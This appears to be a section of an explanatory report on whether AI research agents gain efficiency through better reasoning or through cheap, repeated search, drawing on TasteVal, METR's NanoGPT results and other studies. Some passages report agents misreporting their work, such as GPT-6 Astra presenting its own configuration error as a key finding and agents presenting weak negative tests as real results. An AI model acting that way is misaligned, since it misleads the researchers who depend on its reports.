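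The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year. At that rate, it would have fallen by about 0.04 in the roughly nine months between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, while the multiplier rose eightfold. Better predictions of individual results therefore probably explain little of the gain in efficiency.

The best human researchers also handled noise better than Fable 5.1. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, these researchers measured the run-to-run variance in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variance. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different seed, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. Models could probably fix this without becoming much more intelligent, since repeating runs is mostly a matter of habit.

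Neither the models nor the human experts invented a method. An AI classifier sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how new the ideas were, and all of them tuned, combined or modified published methods. About 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs contained no inventions either. Of the human experts' submissions, 72% combined published methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified one. The tasks may not have required new ideas, or 40 GPU hours may have been too little to develop any.

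Models also did worse when they had to work out for themselves what counted as success. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation set. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts the models were compared with had also been able to see their own scores. Both models built their own tests: Opus 5 often used public datasets chosen to resemble the hidden validation set, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

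### What eight small tasks leave out

Every TasteVal task runs on a single GPU, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. Researchers at a leading lab often wait much longer for a less reliable result, and their experiments may be too large to repeat. Multipliers for individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so another set of eight tasks could have produced quite a different average. Jaffe and Sherburn say they are more confident in the trend than in any single model's multiplier.

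TasteVal also gives researchers a problem to solve, so it can't measure whether they would choose a good one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If models improve more slowly at choosing problems than at solving them, a lab could very efficiently answer questions that don't matter much.

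That gap also affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the estimated chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, but the calculation assumes that every part of research taste improves equally fast.

### A problem that people had already worked on for two years

In July 2026, METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Since 2024, contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

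METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. Agents tend to improve quickly at first and then slow down, so an agent makes more progress than a person only on budgets below the horizon. METR estimated that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI's estimates.

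Opus 4.8's horizon was about $3,300, at which point it had made training about 1.3% faster. METR spent up to $10,000 on each agent's run. That would pay a person for an improvement of about 4%, but Opus 4.8 finished at about 1.5%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If paying a person for a 1% gain cost $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400.

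The expenditure horizon combines wages, thinking and experiments, so it isn't a compute multiplier, but METR's figures allow a rough comparison of compute. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agents' runs, and the best agents found the equivalent of one or two human contributions. METR interviewed two people who had set about 25 records between them, one of whom said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, or roughly $300 per record between them, so the agents used at least ten times as much experiment compute per improvement. Part of the reason is that METR gave the agents 32 GPUs around the clock, which probably led to a lot of waste, though METR doubts a more efficient set-up would have produced much larger improvements.

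Opus 4.8 came close to the best experts on TasteVal but did much worse on NanoGPT. A likely reason is that people had already used most of the obvious ideas on NanoGPT, whereas on a new problem a researcher can get far by combining published methods well. METR estimates that on NanoGPT an original idea took about eight times as much work per 1% gain as a borrowed one. Leading labs have also spent years improving their training recipes, so NanoGPT may be a better guide than TasteVal to how much compute AI researchers would save at those labs.

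However, METR tested only older models, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports how newer models did in a related contest to improve the optimizer. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 ran almost three times as long as Opus 4.8, but it was already ahead after 24 hours, when it had closed about 41% of the gap and Opus 4.8 about 16%. Newer models are getting better even at problems that people have worked on heavily, though none had matched the human record.

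### What this means for the three positions

TasteVal's results best fit the view that skill multiplies the value of each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the runs off at various points from 10 to 40 hours, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4, as one would expect if it learned about twice as much as the experts from every GPU hour. If it were replacing experiments with reasoning, its advantage should have been largest early on, before the experts had results to learn from.

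The effect of reasoning settings also fits this view. Opus 5 proposed 22 experiments per run at its highest setting and 19 at its lowest, but its multiplier was more than twice as high at the highest setting. Better reasoning seems to have improved its experiments without making them unnecessary.

Models still need experiments, as the sceptics say. Late in the budget, after 30 GPU hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still found a better solution. But a multiplier of 2.3 is higher than three of Forethought's five interviewees guessed for better experiment design. They were thinking of work at a leading lab and copies no smarter than its staff, so TasteVal doesn't prove them wrong. It does make the lowest guesses, of 10–15%, look too pessimistic for small experiments.

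A model would have to be a little over four times as efficient as Opus 5.5 to need only a tenth as much compute as the best experts. Reaching that level would take about six months at the pace since December 2025, or about two and a half years at the earlier pace. The longer estimate may be more accurate if much of the recent acceleration comes from the experts' curves flattening.

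## Whether AI research agents reason or search over many attempts

An agent can achieve a high compute multiplier by thinking carefully about each experiment, or by trying many changes that each take little compute and keeping whatever works. These approaches can be hard to tell apart on a small problem, and TasteVal's models did well without inventing any methods. At a leading lab, where each attempt takes far more compute, an agent could save a great deal by learning a lot from a few results, but would save little if it needed dozens of tries to find one improvement.

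### Hill-climbing and tree search

Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, is a simple research agent. A language model edits the training code of a small model, trains the small model for about five minutes on one H100, and checks its loss on text held back from training. If the loss is the lowest so far, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it undoes the edit. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that in about two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by about 11%.

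Computer scientists call this greedy hill-climbing, because the agent keeps only changes that improve the result. It can miss improvements that need two changes at once. When Karpathy modernised LeCun's 1989 network, for example, dropout needed longer training. A greedy agent might try dropout alone, see no gain and undo it, then test longer training without it and never combine the two. Tree search avoids this problem by keeping earlier programs, including weaker ones, as branches the agent can return to, though some runs go to branches that produce no improvement.

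Greedy hill-climbing also rewards luck. Suppose none of the 700 changes has any effect, so that only noise separates the scores. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. On average, the number of useless changes the agent keeps is:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{701} \approx 6$$

Some of the changes that Karpathy's agent kept were new random seeds. But he said the improvements were real and added up, and 20 is well above 6.

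### What would count as reasoning

A researcher who uses reasoning states a hypothesis, chooses a test that could refute it, and changes course if the hypothesis fails. An agent running Hugging Face's masking experiment, for example, could propose that masking helps by hiding unrelated documents, predict a larger gain on long sequences than on short ones, and train on both to check. If the gain were no larger on long sequences, the agent would drop that explanation and any other ideas that depended on it. A hill-climbing agent could try masking at one length, see no gain, and undo the change.

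Most agents do some reasoning and some searching over many attempts. Their edits come from a model trained on a lot of text about machine learning, whereas random edits would mostly break the program. Judging how much an agent reasons requires checking whether its results affect what it tries next as well as which edits it keeps.

### What agents do with their results

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. Some tasks were routine, such as setting up a molecular simulation, while others required the agent to discover something hidden, such as which ions a sample contained. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. Sonnet 4.5 then gave each step in the agents' written records a label such as hypothesis, test or change of belief,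 and the team counted how often certain patterns appeared.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| Agent gathered evidence and then ignored it | 68% |
| Agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Agent revised a belief after a test refuted it | 26% |
| Agent used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Not all of these runs are failures, since an agent whose first idea was right had nothing to revise. Agents updated a belief in only 29% of runs, and a refutation led to a revision in 26%, so when they did change their minds, it was usually because a test had gone against them. People are often bad at revising their beliefs too, as many of Schunn and Anderson's students were.

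Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason the same way whatever the task, though in their data agents ignored evidence less often on tasks that required them to discover something (60% of runs) than on routine tasks (82%). A higher rate on routine tasks makes sense, because the output of a routine step often gives no reason to change anything. But 60% is still very high for problems that depend on interpreting results.

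The team also started agents off with steps from an earlier successful run. On a routine machine learning task, one or two steps were enough to improve the results. On the tasks that needed the most reasoning, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

Repeated attempts can hide this weakness. On identifying ions and working out a molecule's structure, an agent's chance of succeeding every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts. If each attempt independently had a 55% chance of success, an agent would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five of five attempts, and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A lab that can recognise the right answer, for example from the loss on held-out text, can therefore get excellent results from an unreliable reasoner by running more attempts.

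### How much the search strategy matters

Agents differ in their model and in their scaffold, the software that passes results to the model and determines what it can do. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the model's reasoning ability explained far more of the variation in success than the scaffold did. But they compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, so their result doesn't rule out a larger effect from the search strategy.

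*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agent strategies, all using GPT-5.4. Each agent tried to improve existing programs on 18 machine learning tasks, making three attempts per task with 100 runs in each. Gain is the average improvement, as a share of the range between the worst and best possible scores.

| Agent | How it chooses what to try | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search, with a journal of what it has learned | Gain of 0.193 |
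| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing | Gain of 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best program or repairs failed ones | Middle |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution of a population of programs | Middle |
| The AI Scientist v1 | A list of ideas, each pursued separately | Near the bottom |
| AIRA | Tree search that uses a standard formula to choose branches | Last |

The simplest strategy almost tied with the most complex. Greedy search did well where many small edits helped but got stuck where few did. Zou and colleagues therefore built a seventh agent that starts greedily and branches out when progress stalls, and it beat the other six.

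The best results came from agents that improved early, moved far from the original program and concentrated on a few directions. Neither the number of different kinds of solution an agent tried nor the number of tokens it used correlated significantly with its final score. These findings are only correlational, but they don't fit the idea that agents succeed mainly by trying as many different things as possible.

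The rules people give an agent can also turn it into a hill-climber. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one language model worked on an image classifier for ten weeks. It ran about 100 experiments, changing one thing at a time, and used roughly 2,400 GPU hours. The researchers chose an unusual kind of network so that the agent couldn't rely on standard recipes.

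One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on a set of small photos. The agent then ran dozens of experiments with little progress, and began improving again after the researchers gave it access to published papers. The model hadn't changed, but other parts of the set-up changed at the same time. This was also a single run, so the papers may not have been the reason.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's preference for small, safe changes to their own rule, which told it to discard any change that didn't beat the best result so far. An agent that follows this rule does a greedy search, however well it can reason. They attribute the rest to the agent's caution after bold ideas had failed and to its reliance on papers the model already knew.

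*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that instructions matter. The team gave four agents 12 hours and eight H200 GPUs to improve on the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. At least one agent succeeded on every benchmark, almost always through routine engineering such as tuning the learning rate or making the network larger. The team then added instructions for coming up with ideas, managing experiments and stopping regularly to go through a checklist. The average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for GPT-5.4. The agents' ideas also became more varied and drew more on the science behind the problem.

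### Research questions with no score to climb

All the agents that Zou and Zhong tested had a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without one. They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public, and gave each question to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and GPUs for experiments. Those researchers then graded the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and clearly rejected both.

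The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the ones the authors had taken. They then rejected these directions after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agents followed the steps of reasoning, with a hypothesis, a test and a change of course, but their tests were too weak to refute anything, and they presented their negative results as real findings.

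They didn't search heavily either. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, used less than half of the $3,000 and finished with hours to spare. They had AI reviewers assess dozens of drafts. The reviewers accepted none, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

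Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had done the work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), two members of the team acknowledge they already had a well-known position in the debate about AI improving itself. Their co-authors also disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become too attached to their early conclusions.

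Epoch AI found similar problems when it tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria for human work on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The molecular biologists Dunbar observed usually suspected a mistake in the method first, which would have been correct here.

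A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. So without a score to improve, agents searched much less, but they didn't make up for it with better reasoning.

### Easy gains first

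If agents mostly find the obvious improvements, they should do well at first and then stall. The NanoGPT speedrun has a public record of every improvement, so agents can be compared with people. METR classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast, by how hard each idea would have been to think of. Easy and moderately difficult ideas, such as adopting a faster library, multiplied the speed by about 21. Deeper ideas, like the optimizer Muon, contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.5.

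An AI agent shared credit with a person for four of the records. All four used easy or moderately difficult ideas that already existed elsewhere. Two sped up training by only about 1%, compared with 21% for Muon. But METR found that recent human records were similar, so these four cases can't show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. One of the agents also discovered that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug people had missed for months.

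Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, compare research to picking apples. A person can reach the whole tree, and an agent picks faster but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is:

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of apples the agent can reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find apples. Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the apples and finds them three times as fast as a person, with $r_H = 1$.

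| Amount spent | Apples left by the agent alone | Apples left by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 61% |
| 1 | 43% | 37% |
| 2 | 40% | 14% |

The agent is ahead until each has spent about 0.8, which METR calls the expenditure horizon. After that, running the agent for longer or running a second copy achieves very little. A more capable model could reach a higher level and would bring another burst of progress.

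Opus 4.8's results on NanoGPT fit this well, since it made most of its progress with the first third of its budget. Claude Fable 5's results in the related optimizer contest fit less well. It made half of its progress after the first day, so it was still far from its ceiling at that point.

Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the model leaves out the compute that experiments use. They suspect agents will find it relatively hard to improve pretraining because testing a change at scale is slow and expensive, so researchers may have to think deeply about what to test. If so, agents would be weakest at the research that uses the largest experiments.

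### When agents beat researchers' ideas

Anthropic's work on automated alignment research is evidence that agents can do more than make improvements that people have left undone. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods and data that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. These methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so the agents hadn't just found tricks for scoring well on particular benchmarks.

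This result is impressive, but an agent can win such a comparison without having better ideas. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 30 ideas is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 300 is about 2.9. An agent whose typical idea was no better than a researcher's could therefore win by testing ten times as many.

Chen and colleagues also had the agents start from the researchers' ideas, but this didn't improve the results. The agents' own starting ideas may have been just as good, which would mean they have good research taste. Or the starting point may have hardly mattered because the agents went on to test and change so much, which would mean they are good at searching. As in autoresearch, the agents could use benchmarks to check whether a change had worked.

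Agents are also succeeding more often in everyday research at OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, rather than from better agents.

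Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Monitoring requires an agent to notice evidence and respond to it, which the older agents in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues often failed to do. But spotting a known kind of problem takes less reasoning than working out what an unexpected result means.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If that answer is accurate, a team with agents and 70 GPUs is about as well off as one with 100 GPUs and no agents, so having agents is like having about 1.4 times as much compute. That benefit includes the time agents save on coding, so better experiments account for only part of it.

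### Whether agents search because attempts are cheap

Karpathy's agent tried 700 changes, which may have been a sensible choice rather than a sign of poor reasoning. It tried about 35 changes for each one it kept. At five minutes each, 35 runs take about 3 GPU hours and cost about $7, or 20 cents per run, at the price Jaffe and Sherburn used. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5's thinking, coding and checking cost about $8 per proposed experiment, which is about as much as all 35 runs, so there is little point in thinking that hard about each one.

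Searching over many attempts takes far more compute when the experiments are larger. If each attempt took 300 GPU hours, like Hugging Face's small test runs, 35 attempts would take 10,500 GPU hours. All 700 would take 210,000, about three quarters of what SmolLM3's final training run used. A lab could run very few searches that large, so an agent that couldn't use reasoning to narrow down what to try would be of limited use.

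Agents can manage with fewer attempts when compute is limited. Opus 5.5 did so in TasteVal, at least if we count proposed experiments rather than training runs. Together with the effects of Safdar's rule and Zhong's added instructions, this suggests that much of the heavy searching on problems with a score happens because runs take little compute and because of how people set up the agents.

The ease of making many attempts can't explain the failures on open-ended questions. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had plenty of money left and still settled for weak tests. It also doesn't explain why agents ignored so much evidence when identifying ions, since each test used up some of a limited sample. Those agents used models that are now more than a year old, so newer ones may handle evidence better, but Epoch AI found poor judgment in some of the newest models.

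Researchers could test the two explanations directly by giving an agent the same problem several times, with fewer runs allowed each time. If the agent searches only because runs are cheap, it should choose more informative experiments as the limit tightens, and need fewer of them for each improvement. If it still needs as many, it will also need as many at a leading lab, where each run could cost thousands of times as much.
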